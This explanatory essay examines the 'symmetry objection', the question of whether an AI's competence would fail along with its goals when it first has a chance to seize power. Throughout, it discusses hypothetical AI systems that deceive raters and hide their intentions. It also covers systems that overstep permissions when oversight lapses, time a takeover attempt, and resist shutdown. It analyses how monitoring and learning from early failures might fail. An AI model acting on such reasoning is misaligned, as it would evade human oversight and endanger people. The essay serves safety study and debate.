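# The symmetry objection: if an AI never practised seizing power, would it be any good at it?

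## The objection and the argument it answers

AI takeover is the possibility that an AI system could gain lasting control over people, institutions or resources against the wishes of its overseers. One argument for taking this possibility seriously is that developers cannot let a system practise on a real chance to seize power (a power opportunity), so they cannot train it to turn such a chance down. The symmetry objection is the skeptical reply that the system has had no practice at exploiting a power opportunity either. On this view, a situation strange enough to undo the system's good conduct should also undo its competence, so the system should fail clumsily instead of dangerously.

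### How training shapes a model

These systems are neural networks, large arrays of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a piece of text, into an output. Developers train a network rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They run it on an example, score its output, and use a procedure called gradient descent to shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. A language model is scored at first on how well it predicts the next fragment of a human text, and later on such things as whether a computer program it wrote worked or whether a human rater approved of its answer.

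In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay about an imaginary model named Alex, the developers aim to make Alex competent at a wide variety of tasks and "behaviorally safe", which means that its conduct looks acceptable to the people who evaluate it. Competence is the ability to bring about an outcome, whatever it is. A model's goal, in the broad sense used here, is whatever in the model determines which outcomes it uses its competence to bring about. The goal includes the model's restraints, which are the things it will not do along the way. A chess program that played to lose as expertly as it now plays to win would have the same competence but a different goal.

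Training scores a model's behaviour only in the situations that come up during training. In any other situation, the model does whatever its weights happen to produce. Researchers call the range of training situations, and how often each occurs, the training distribution. They call a new situation out of distribution when it differs from that range. Only differences that affect the model's behaviour matter. A procedure for driving red cars will also work for blue ones, but it may fail on an icy road.

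### The argument from situations that nobody can test

The best-known statement of the argument is in Yudkowsky (2022), *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would be lethal. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now publishes a version of the list. He argues that developers cannot run a lethally dangerous system, watch whether it kills or deceives its operators, and then penalise it if it does. They have to train good conduct in safe conditions and rely on it to carry over to dangerous ones. In a later entry, he argues that a model first considers defeating its creators "for real" when it expects to succeed. Developers can imitate that situation in a toy setting, but Yudkowsky expects training there to produce shallow patches that would break in a far more capable system.

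He adds that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." A model is aligned, in the field's usage, if it has the goal its developers intended. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made the same claim in 2022 and illustrated it with a story about a fictional team that trains a system in many games and simulations. The team teaches the system to let designated characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. All of this works, and the team concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system becomes able to master fields far from anything in its training, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Some of the old lessons still hold. If the team had trained the system not to assume that bad situations are unlikely, for example, that correction would last because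 it makes the system's reasoning more accurate. But the lesson about accepting removal does not hold, and the system starts to resist shutdown and to deceive the team when deception helps.

Soares's story depends on a sudden growth in ability. In the essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a version that does not. He divides a model's possible inputs, meaning its whole circumstances, including its surroundings, its history and the actions open to it, into safe and dangerous ones. An input is dangerous when successful rogue behaviour is a real option in it. This can happen in training, if a security hole would let the model copy itself out, and a public deployment can be a safe input if oversight is close enough. Developers train and test on safe inputs but need good behaviour on dangerous ones, and they cannot reverse a full loss of control. Carlsmith calls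 this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Overseers can train and test a model only in situations where its misconduct would not be catastrophic.
2. A real power opportunity is not such a situation. If the model takes it and succeeds, the overseers get no second try.
3. The model's conduct at its first power opportunity therefore depends on how well its goal carries over from safe situations.
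4. Goals carry over to new situations less well than competence does, so the goal, restraints included, may well fail there.
5. A model with some other far-reaching goal has a reason to take power, because power is useful for almost any such goal. (The field calls this instrumental convergence.)
6. The model's competence does carry over, so its attempt may succeed.
7. A model that behaved well in every test may therefore still take over.

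The first three steps are weak on their own, because something untested will not necessarily fail. Carlsmith points out that he can be quite confident his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance, and that engineers landed people on the Moon without rehearsing the whole mission. He does not think staged opportunities reliably solve the problem, though, since a capable model may recognise the fake and wait for a real one.

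The argument also has a gap at steps 4 and 5. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that a goal can carry over imperfectly without catastrophic results. An imperfect goal means odd behaviour on some inputs, but a takeover requires the model to grab for power on a dangerous input it actually meets.

Step 4 is also disputed. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) defends the reverse ranking, arguing that judging outcomes is probably easier than bringing them about. An August 2026 post, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, rejects the common intuition that good conduct should carry over for the same reasons that skill does.

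### The objection in three strengths

The symmetry objection leaves steps 1 to 3 alone and puts them to a different use. Its own premises are short.

- A power opportunity is out of distribution for the model.
- If a situation is novel enough for the model's goal to fail, it is novel enough for the model's competence to fail.
- A takeover requires the goal to fail and the competence to hold.
- Therefore a power opportunity does not lead to a takeover.

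The objection depends on the second premise, which has three versions. The strong version allows no exceptions, so no danger follows from the argument. The moderate version describes a tendency for whatever upsets the goal to upset competence too, which makes danger less likely than steps 1 to 7 suggest. Under the burden version, which makes no claim about what models will do, a defender who uses novelty to explain why goals fail must give a reason for not applying the same reasoning to skill.

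Each version of the objection needs a different answer. One well-understood way for goals to fail while skills hold would refute the strong version but not the moderate one, which is about how often this happens. The burden version calls for an argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer one. They argue that the world corrects a model's mistaken beliefs, but nothing corrects its choice of goal in the same way. This is the core of the asymmetry reply, the claim that competence carries over better than goals because it gets broader and more reliable feedback. So the 2022 texts do not simply overlook the symmetry, though it is a separate question whether their reason is good enough.

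The strength of the objection also depends on which version of the argument it targets. Yudkowsky's ranking applies only to systems whose capabilities have already begun to generalise far, and Soares's story assumes the growth in ability. A skeptic who says that competence will fail in unfamiliar territory is denying that this condition holds, which doesn't refute the ranking itself. MIRI's answer is a forecast about developers, so it tells us little about any particular model. MIRI expects developers to keep going until they have a system that can work far outside its training, because a system that can't do so could not do the great tasks people want from advanced AI.

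In the other case, which Carlsmith treats as standard, the model's abilities stay fixed and only its options change. He compares giving a kind and honest person the chance to kill you and steal your money with giving them the same chance after they take an intelligence-enhancing drug. The objection is strongest in the case without the drug, because the model must exploit a new kind of opening with the skills it already has, and a defender of the argument cannot just assume that those skills are enough.

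Skeptics can also put the objection as a dilemma in which humans keep control either way. If an opportunity to seize power resembles the situations in training, the values instilled there apply, and the model turns it down as it turned down smaller temptations before. If it doesn't resemble them, the model's skills transfer no better than its values, and any attempt fails.

### Four outcomes and some arithmetic

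*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes measuring a system's reliability in new situations on two axes, capabilities and alignment, instead of the single scale engineers usually use. If each either holds or fails, an opportunity to seize power has four possible outcomes.

| | Competence holds | Competence fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal holds** | The model declines the opportunity and carries on with its work | The model means no harm and does its work badly |
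| **Goal fails** | **DANGEROUS FAILURE: the model pursues something its trainers did not intend, and can bring it about** | Incompetent failure: the model misbehaves and bungles it |

The dispute is about the lower row. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues something unintended, and capability misgeneralisation when the model stops being competent at anything there. Incompetent failure can still do harm, but it does not end in lasting control, and it alerts the overseers.

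The strong version amounts to the claim that the dangerous cell is empty. That does not follow from goals and skills being equally fragile. Suppose, for illustration, that each fails 30% of the time at a power opportunity. How often the dangerous cell occurs still depends on how often both fail together.

| How the failures overlap | Both fail | Goal alone fails (dangerous) | Competence alone fails | Neither fails |
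|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 30% | **0%** | 0% | 70% |
| Independently | 9% | **21%** | 21% | 49% |
| Never together | 0% | **30%** | 30% | 40% |

The failure rates are the same in every row, and the danger runs from nothing to 30%. In general, let *g* be the chance that the goal fails and *q* the chance that competence fails in those cases where the goal has failed. Then

chance of dangerous failure = *g* × (1 − *q*).

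If the two failures are independent, *q* equals competence's ordinary failure rate, 0.3, and the result is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The strong version needs *q* to be exactly 1. Equal fragility does not guarantee that, but a common cause would, meaning something about the new situation that makes competence fail whenever it makes the goal fail.

The moderate version of the objection fares better under the same formula. If nine in ten goal failures also involve a failure of competence, the danger falls from 21% to 3%. That is a large reduction and a point in the skeptics' favour, but some risk remains at each opportunity to seize power. The reduction is less reassuring if there are many such opportunities, and Carlsmith notes that each later move to a new set of dangerous inputs is a separate "try". Twenty independent opportunities at 3% each would give about a 46% chance of at least one dangerous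 failure. The true figure could be much lower, because copies of one model tend to behave alike and the opportunities may therefore not be independent.

The two failure rates may also differ. Let *c* be the overall chance that competence fails. The danger is at least *g* − *c*, because competence cannot fail alongside the goal more often than it fails at all. If goals fail 30% of the time and competence only 10%, at least 20% of cases are dangerous however the failures overlap. This is why defenders put so much effort into showing that competence fails less often than the goal. The danger is also at most 1 − *c*. If a model would bungle 99 out of 100 opportunities to seize power whatever its goal, the danger is at most 1%, regardless of overlap. But a skeptic who argues this way is no longer relying on symmetry. They are claiming that seizing power is very hard, and that claim needs its own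 evidence.

### Where the dilemma breaks

Each branch of the dilemma has a weak spot. On the first, an opportunity to seize power resembles training, so "trained values apply". That is reassuring only if training instilled the right values, and Carlsmith gives two reasons why it might not have. Raters may reward a model for lies they fail to detect, in which case the model will tend to lie in familiar situations. A model may also behave well in tests because it is waiting for a chance to do otherwise. Such a model has a goal that its overseers never saw, and it still has that goal when a situation resembles training.

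The word "resembles" is also a problem, because a situation can be like training in some features but not others, and a model's skills need not depend on the same features as its restraints. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to administer servers while engineers review its logs, and the agent learns to stay within its permissions when somebody is reviewing. One day the review lapses, and the agent can tell. The operating system, passwords and network are unchanged, so everything the agent's skill depends on is familiar. Only the lack of review is new, and the agent's restraint depended on review. So the situation resembles training in what matters for the skill but not in what matters for the restraint, a case the dilemma doesn't cover.

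Carlsmith describes a similar case in a footnote. A laboratory may have enough oversight to cover only some of a set of otherwise indistinguishable inputs, which makes the covered ones safe and the rest dangerous. A skeptic can correctly answer that if the model cannot tell the two kinds apart either, it has no way to behave worse on the dangerous ones. But that answer does not address a model that *can* tell them apart, like the server agent, or a model that occasionally misbehaves on both kinds, since overseers catch its lapses only on the inputs they cover.

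Most novelty, however, affects neither skill nor restraint. Carlsmith imagines training an AI that never deals with a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. During training the AI has access to a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with nearly any task, and its developers train it not to press the button. It almost certainly won't press it when it first meets a Dolphins fan, because its restraint doesn't depend on which team a user supports. The developers can check this beforehand by also leaving fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then testing how the AI behaves with them. Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison is limited, since the move from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any shift that developers can rehearse in this way.

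A power opportunity may be new in the features that a model's skill depends on, in the features that its restraint depends on, in both, or in neither. The dilemma covers the last two cases. If only the features that skill depends on are new, the model stays well-meaning and does poorly. If only the features that restraint depends on are new, the model is dangerous because it can act skillfully without restraint.

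The server example shows that this last combination is possible, which is logically enough to defeat the strong version. It does not show that real opportunities to seize power have the same combination. Lasting control over a society requires much more than server administration, so a skeptic can accept that one break-in would go smoothly while denying that the rest of the campaign would.

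## The skeptics' case: takeover needs skills that nothing trains

Skeptics who grant that one break-in might go smoothly argue that the rest of a takeover would not, because it needs skills that developers never train or test. Every complex program has bugs and every human being has blind spots, so they expect the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people at most intellectual work) to have flaws too. Its developers will fix the flaws that interfere with its job and have no reason to look for the rest. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories, and they did not hurt his chess. Likewise, a company that builds a system to make paperclips will correct its mistakes about wire but not its mistakes about geopolitics.

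Nobody can correct a model's restraint or its plotting at a real opportunity to seize power, and it has no worked examples from which to learn how to run a secret worldwide conspiracy. This lack of training is the common cause that the symmetry objection needs, since it could weaken both the model's restraint and its skill at taking over.

### Trying and succeeding

An AI needs more ability to succeed at a takeover than to escape its overseers and attempt one. Skeptics think this gap is very large. If so, many systems would be able to try before any could win, and the earliest and buggiest would try first. Each failure would warn people, who would learn what the plan was, watch for it in future and put more money into safety research.

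On this view, the second threshold is high because the AI has to defeat everybody. People hold nearly all the resources, can live and fight without computers or electricity, and can inspect or delete the system until it openly rebels. The AI also cannot work out some steps by thought alone. A chat log does not contain enough information for even a very clever AI to guess a stranger's password on the first try. A new weapon needs experiments, which take time, go wrong and may attract attention.

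Defenders answer that the gap may be narrow. Programs for the board game Go went from beating some good players to clearly surpassing the best in a few months. Skeptics reply that a Go program can practise against itself at machine speed, whereas self-driving cars took far longer than expected because data on rare road events accumulates only as fast as cars drive. They think most of a takeover resembles driving. That seems right for the steps that depend on how people react, but not for breaking into computers, since software can practise against other software as quickly as it can play Go.

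The two thresholds also support a narrower conclusion than the strong version of the objection. They imply that early takeover attempts will fail, but not that attempts will keep failing once systems pass the second threshold. Many skeptics accept this. They hope that by then people will have learned from many failed or harmless AGIs how to handle a dangerous one, and will have other AIs to use against it.

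### Why practice matters

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks an AI system gets good only at what it has a chance to practise. He is answering people who expect systems that automate AI research to become superintelligent (far better than people at practically every intellectual task) soon afterwards, without leaving the data centre. Reed thinks a data centre offers little to practise on. He points to how companies now improve their models. Mechanize, which builds training exercises for AI developers, says one engineer spends a week on each exercise to patch one observed failure. Reed reasons that if skill spread easily from one field to another, AI companies would have shown convincing evidence of it by now.

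Reed argues that most tasks have no examples for an AI to learn from, so needing fewer examples would not help a better learner. The internet contains plenty of writing about negotiating or running a campaign, but hardly any record of the steps somebody took to do it. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, he says, training on text is like training AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing games, on chess commentary instead.

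Reed doubts that simulation can replace real practice. A system shut in a data centre cannot easily tell whether it is improving at the real task or only at a proxy. On SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Simulations also lack other people's real reactions, since nobody knows what buyers, voters or rivals will do until they do it. Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, but by about the fifth minute of play, his picture of the game is almost useless for predicting what will happen.

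Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes a similar position in Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy. He argues that AI agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast they can improve. In April 2025 he also found agents that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because a bad paragraph does little harm and a bad purchase costs money. Errors would matter even more in a takeover attempt, since one serious mistake could end it.

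Narayanan also said that the most convincing evidence against his view would be a real-world ability developed wholly or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would accept an agent that was slow and expensive because it checked everything three times, since he does not expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

Neither man treats incompetence as a permanent safeguard. Reed does not rule out superintelligence and doubts the world will look remotely normal in fifty years. Narayanan says that "we should assume every model will be capable of escape and self-reproduction" and that safety should not depend on either being difficult. His paper *AI as Normal Technology* describes a future in which people and organisations keep most of the control and human work increasingly consists of controlling AI. His optimism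 rests mainly on what people build around the models.

If skill comes from deployment, as the practice argument holds, AI systems will gain it as they are deployed, which is awkward for skeptics. A company that has AI agents negotiate contracts, direct staff and defend networks gives them practice at much of what a takeover involves. The argument is therefore strong for a system that leaves the data centre with no experience of the world, but much weaker for one that has worked in the world for years. Reed's timetable is also open to doubt. A reader of his essay objected that neural networks sometimes start to generalise abruptly after long training, an effect known as grokking, and nobody knows how much data it would take for general skill to appear in that way.

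### What a takeover would demand

Defenders point out that developers already want AI systems that can plan strategy, influence people, secure computers, do engineering and run large organisations. Running a multinational corporation has far more in common with taking control of a society than chess has with sound political judgement, so Fischer may be the wrong comparison. The overlap is greater for some parts of a takeover than for others.

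| What a takeover demands | What ordinary work trains | What ordinary work leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the chance | Reading logs and permissions, noticing that a safeguard is missing | Telling a real lapse from a staged one, judging the odds of something nobody has tried |
| Long secrecy | Keeping confidences, and short deceptions if raters fail to notice them | Keeping a story consistent for months, across many copies, while investigators look for the truth |
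| Managing people | Persuading, delegating, negotiating, running projects | Keeping the loyalty of accomplices who find out what they are part of |
| Acting under opposition | Games, security exercises, business competition | Facing opponents who can change the rules or cut the power |

Of the skills a takeover would need, ordinary work best trains the ability to recognise an opportunity. A security agent's job is to find vulnerabilities, and it gets a clear signal when it finds one. Judging whether to act on an opportunity is harder to learn. A model that mistakes a test for a real opportunity reveals its intentions, and it may get no second chance to improve its judgement.

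Secrecy is the hardest skill to practise, because an AI that is caught loses the position it was trying to protect. Skeptics can also ask why a model that still makes mistakes at everything else would make none at hiding its intentions. One possible answer is that hiding can be easy when it requires only ordinary good behaviour, since a model that does its job well and attempts nothing has little to conceal. Hiding becomes difficult when the model has to gather resources or contact accomplices.

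Managing people and acting under opposition raise a different problem, because success at both depends on how good everyone else is. Narayanan makes this point about running a company, where the aim is to beat rivals. If everybody can use the same AI, one copy of it has no obvious advantage. A rogue AI would likewise face people who have AI assistants of their own. Cotra worries that those assistants might not stay on the human side. If powerful AI systems all lack loyalty to people, they may coordinate instead of keeping one another in check.

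Some skeptics add that no single agent is likely to be near the top in all these fields at once, just as an Olympic triathlete would lose a relay race to a team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. But people specialise partly because training time is short and one body cannot suit every sport, and these limits may apply less to AI. The language model GPT-4, for example, was better than the earlier GPT-3 at nearly everything. An AI could also hand work to specialised programs, so it need not excel at every task itself.

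### How errors compound

An agent that is reasonably skilled at each step of a plan can easily fail at the whole plan. If all *n* steps must work, and each works independently with probability *p*, the plan succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. For example, a plan with twenty steps that each have a 95% chance of working has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of success.

| Number of steps | 90% reliable | 95% reliable | 99% reliable |
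|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% |

The table helps the skeptics less than it first appears to. A 36% chance of losing control of the world would be an emergency, even though the plan would usually fail. The chance that a 20-step plan succeeds falls below 1% only if each step works less than about 80% of the time. The table also assumes that steps fail independently. If one weakness tends to spoil several steps together, the chance that all twenty succeed is higher than the table shows.

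The skeptics, however, expect an AI to be excellent at some steps and hopeless at others, rather than equally reliable at all of them. If a plan needs nineteen steps that each have a 99% chance of success and one that has a 5% chance, its overall chance is about 4%, because a plan can be no more likely to succeed than its weakest necessary step. Lack of practice at one necessary step could therefore protect people better than a modest error rate at every step.

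An agent that can correct its own errors is more likely to finish a long task. Suppose it errs on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five errors before they do lasting damage. Only 1% of steps then end in failure, and its chance of completing twenty steps rises from 36% to 82%. Cotra expects reliability to improve in roughly this way. She thought the systems of 2025 were already superhuman at some tasks, including some programming, but worse than people at noticing their own errors and learning from few examples. If those two abilities reach human level, developers might not need to improve reliability one task at a time. She imagines that ten million practice runs on video games could cut the number of real cases a model needs to learn a lawyer's job from ten million to ten thousand. Narayanan thought closing the gap would probably take a long time, but conceded that it might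 not.

An agent can fix an error in a program and rerun it, but it cannot make an investigator forget a suspicious message. Suppose half of the agent's errors reveal the plot and it repairs all the others perfectly. At an error rate of 5%, each step exposes the plot with probability 2.5%, so the agent gets through twenty steps undetected about 60% of the time. Improving those odds would require a lower error rate or a plan with fewer exposed steps. Evidence that agents recover well in ordinary work therefore only partly supports the defenders, because ordinary work seldom involves an opponent looking for the first mistake.

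### An agent that knows its weaknesses

The arithmetic so far applies to a fixed plan, but an agent can choose its plan. Defenders argue that training across many fields rewards an accurate picture of the world, which should include the agent's own limits. An AI that has read every manual on backflips will still fall over the first time it tries one in a robot body. If it knows this, it can choose a plan that needs no backflips, or persuade someone to train it. A patient system might build up money and influence through ordinary business, using only a computer, and delay riskier moves until it was ready.

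Skeptics reply that every plan includes some step that, like a backflip, is hard to do without practice. A scheme with many stages and people will at some point require the AI to act without adequate data and take a chance. Self-correction also has limits. A reasoner who is completely certain that the Earth is flat will explain away contrary evidence with ever more elaborate theories.

Judging your own abilities is a skill, and an AI that has never run a conspiracy has had no feedback on its estimate of how well it would run one. But it doesn't need a precise estimate if it can recognise that a task is unlike anything it has done and treat that as a reason for caution. Its overseers will catch it if it is too bold, and it will never act if it is too cautious, so the dangerous system is one that is cautious enough to avoid early mistakes but still willing to act later.

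The defenders' best reply may be that an AI could learn the missing skill before attempting a takeover, because much of the practice would look innocent. It could learn to direct accomplices by directing employees, and its overseers would see only a good manager. The skeptics' argument applies best to skills that have no innocent version, such as handling investigators who already suspect the truth.

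Waiting also has a downside, because other AIs are coming. Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity is 1% today and doubles every year, while the number of contending AIs with different goals, starting from one, grows by half every year. If each contender is equally likely to win in the end, the first AI's overall chance is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of contenders. After three years that is 8% divided by about 3.4, or 2.4%, so waiting has improved its chance. If the two growth rates are swapped, its overall chance falls from 1% to about 0.4% over the same three years. The AI then does best to attack at once, however poor its odds. Weak systems therefore have the most reason to act early, which is why skeptics expect a series of doomed attempts.

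That model assumes that each AI cares only about final victory and cannot share it. A commenter under Boaz Barak's 2025 essay *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* asked what would follow if scheming AIs were perfect allies, each content to let a later model take over in its place. They would then have no reason to hurry to beat their rivals. An AI may also have to act because it is about to lose its position. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a hypothetical race in which two companies trail the leader by one month. The group thinks it plausible that the leader's misaligned model, facing shutdown, would not "go down without a fight." Close competition and frequent replacement would make it harder for an AI to wait and make clumsy early attempts more likely.

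### From incompetent to harmless

Suppose the skeptics are right that any one attempt will almost certainly fail. Whether people are safe then depends on what the failure leads to. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that it leads people to put a permanent end to all such attempts. In the remaining cases, life goes on and another attempt follows. After an inconclusive attempt the situation is the same as at the start, so the chance *P* of eventual success satisfies *P* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *d*) × *P*. Solving this gives

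*P* = *s* / (*s* + *d*).

The average number of attempts before the series ends one way or the other is 1/(*s* + *d*).

| Success per attempt (*s*) | Permanent stop per attempt (*d*) | Eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 17 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 20 |

A success rate of 1% per attempt can therefore mean very different risks, depending on how it compares with the chance of a permanent stop. For a permanent stop, people would have to find a fix that works or stop building such systems. Deleting the copy that misbehaved isn't enough, because the developer can train another and competitors may have similar models. However, the 17% figure assumes about seventeen attempts on average, and it is hard to believe that people would learn nothing from the first ten.

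The formula keeps both numbers fixed, but in reality both change between attempts. With *s* fixed at 1% and *d* at 5%, the chance of eventual success is 17%. If each new model is twice as likely to succeed as the last and people respond no better, it rises to about 74%. If models stay the same and the chance of a permanent stop doubles after each attempt, it falls to about 4%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that a high failure rate today does little to settle whether a takeover would eventually succeed. That depends on whether people learn from failures faster than AI systems improve.

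*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) agrees with the skeptics that such an AI would be fallible. It grants that an AI might bungle a plan to kill people and leave survivors, but argues that this lowers the risk only slightly and briefly, because wiping out humanity would soon be well within such a system's abilities. Its greater concern is that an AI could cause a catastrophe by accident. That danger would remain even if the symmetry objection were sound, since the objection concerns deliberate seizures of power.

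*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that moderately superhuman AIs, incapable of anything spectacular, could still defeat humanity because of human incompetence. In the formula, a careless society raises *s* and lowers *d* without any change in the AI. The skeptics' second threshold assumes that people notice an attack and respond with everything they have. If people respond slowly or disagree about what happened, the threshold is lower.

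Clumsy behaviour can also be misleading evidence. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that some kinds of incompetence are a reason to worry more about AI. A model that does a job badly may lack the skill, or it may be good at something else that its training happened to reward, such as producing answers that look right. Only a lack of skill supports the skeptics, and it may be hard to tell from the bad result alone which explanation is correct.

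### The dispute over early failures

The fullest discussion of the skeptics' hope that people will learn in time took place under Barak's essay, which responds to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the central difficulty of aligning a superintelligence is "navigating the gap between before and after". Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, objects that no sharp line separates the two. He argues that AI abilities have grown continuously, if exponentially, that different skills pass the human level at different times, and that people will have better AI tools of their own as they face each new model. He therefore expects many increasingly large accidents, and many chances to learn from them, before any AI could kill everyone.

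One commenter replied that the gap exists however gradually systems become able to win, because lessons from failures people survived must still hold for one they would not survive. Another described this as learning from problems A, B and C how to solve a separate problem D, a takeover attempt by a system able to succeed.

The defenders compared the situation to testing a colleague named Bob as the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Barak instead describes a long series of similar problems, each slightly harder than the last. He says there will be many generations of Bobs, who will do an intern's work, then a manager's, and later perhaps run a town and a province. For the danger to come as a surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. Barak thinks this is possible in principle but highly unlikely.

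The disagreement is over whether a bad goal becomes visible gradually. One commenter imagined an AI whose estimate of its own chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and which attempts a takeover only when the estimate reaches 23%. For 22 days it looks safe. A careful company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18. This would give the company a warning, but with an 18% risk of losing everything. If the AI waits until it is 99% sure, the same trick produces an attempt with a 94% chance of success. In practice the company would not know the threshold or the AI's estimate, and might not be able to shift the estimate at all.

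Barak objects that this treats the AI as a single entity that cares only about takeover. He argues that with many copies in use and several companies releasing models of similar ability, some escape attempts would be detected even if every copy calculated correctly. This is a good point about attempts, and it would raise *d* in the formula above. It is weaker against waiting, because a copy that holds back gives researchers no attempt to detect, and copies of one model with the same information may all hold back together. Barak also argues that a tendency to act covertly should grow, shrink or stay level from one generation of models to the next, and that researchers can measure it while it is still small. He cites his own work, which observed some of this tendency in existing models.

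Another commenter agreed that researchers could probably study scheming in advance but gave reasons why that research might go badly. Suppose that AIs above ability level X can reliably hide their intentions, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, although their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that are bad at hiding. If a new training method makes the signs of scheming disappear, researchers may not know whether they have removed the scheming or taught the model to conceal it.

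This reverses the skeptics' argument from the two thresholds. They expect a series of failed attacks in the long stretch between AIs being able to attempt a takeover and being able to succeed. If AIs learn to hide and wait early in that stretch, it will look peaceful, and the longer it is, the further people will have to extrapolate from the last schemer they caught. In both cases, the difficulty of taking over protects people until an AI can succeed. It produces useful warnings only if some AIs are too impatient or too bad at judging their chances to wait.

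People may also notice a failure without acting on it. Barak allows that they may "explain away" a series of failures and end up in a very bad place. He says that present alignment methods will not scale and that he does not expect success by default. He claims that a failure would come after many missed chances, whereas the book expects only one chance. A commenter pointed out that companies can change their voluntary policies when these become inconvenient, and asked him for the least alarming event that would cause developers to pause. Barak did not name one, and referred back to his general expectation of successes and failures along the way.

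A different commenter, who also expects continuous progress, described what would count as a proper rehearsal. An AI would scheme against its own company, take over a data centre or win the leadership's trust, and do further damage before somebody caught it. He would agree that people had several chances to learn if such incidents were likely to happen several times before an AI could succeed, but he expects progress to be too fast for that. Barak thinks it more likely that many companies will rapidly release models, each only slightly better than the last. He agrees that it would be risky if the leading company had no close competitor and used its best models only internally. People outside the company would then see few of the early failures.

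## Why skills may get better feedback than goals

Skeptics argue that a takeover requires special skills that no developer trains. Defenders of the takeover argument reply that most of those skills draw on general reasoning. They argue that almost everything a model does in training improves its reasoning, while little of it determines its goal. If so, by the time the model first has a chance to seize power, training will have tested its reasoning well but its goal poorly.

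### Almost any task rewards good reasoning

Developers never know exactly what their training tasks teach. Labels contain mistakes, programs contain bugs, and models find strategies nobody thought of. Defenders argue that this does little harm to a model's skill. Suppose engineers want a model to memorise weather data but train it on the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model will be poor at weather, but it will still have gained knowledge. Or suppose they make a video game much harder than they intended by letting the model send only one fragment of text per frame. The model may learn the game slowly but still get better at keeping track of a long sequence of events. Even a model that passes a programming test by fooling the checker gets practice at being clever, provided the checker is hard to fool.

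Goals do not improve through mistakes in this way. If raters reward agreeableness slightly more than sincerity, the model learns to be agreeable, and nothing else in its training corrects this. Defenders add that a model with exactly the intended goal might not get the best score, since it would not tell its graders everything they wanted to hear. They also imagine a model with something like human empathy that keeps questioning whether solving millions of calculus problems is a good use of its time, and so loses out to a model with a stranger goal that just solves them. This second example is speculative, because extra thought puts a model at a disadvantage only if training penalises it or it crowds out useful work. The rater example is much more ordinary, and it means that a goal can go wrong even in familiar situations.

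Defenders also think that good reasoning is simpler to describe than good values. The habit of checking predictions against results works in physics, business and war. What people value seems to have no such short description, so a training process that favours simple solutions should produce general reasoning first. Data about the world is also cheaper and more plentiful than data about what people want, and companies have more to gain, at least early on, from making a model capable than from giving it good values.

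### One planner can serve many goals

A route-finding program takes the destination as an input. A better map helps with any journey but doesn't determine where the driver will want to go. Defenders think that general intelligence works similarly, with one broad planning ability that can be used for different goals. On this view, if a model's goal failed to hold when it had a chance to seize power, the model would not have to learn planning again, because it could use the same ability to pursue its new goal.

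Skills and goals may not be so separate in real systems. No computer can plan perfectly, so a practical system relies on shortcuts, and it may have learned those shortcuts together with the goals they served. A model that learned to negotiate by looking for terms both sides like might be bad at negotiating in bad faith. People are also a doubtful example of a clean separation. In the discussion under Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), a reply to an essay she wrote with Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose says that beliefs and desires get mixed up all the time in human brains.

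Language models show at least some separation between skills and goals, since the same model will argue either side of a court case on request. But the user supplies the goal in that case, and the model has had plenty of practice arguing both sides. This example is weaker evidence about a goal the model has never served.

### Errors in skill come to light

Suppose a model can calculate logarithms, but a quirk in its training data has taught it that the answer to a logarithm problem nearly always starts with the digit 2. Later it uses a logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge, and it gets the first digit wrong. The simulated bridge behaves absurdly, or the answer contradicts another calculation. The model looks for the mistake, traces it to the logarithm, and recalculates it without relying on the habit. No trainer has to step in, because the habit interfered with the model's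 own goal of producing a working simulation.

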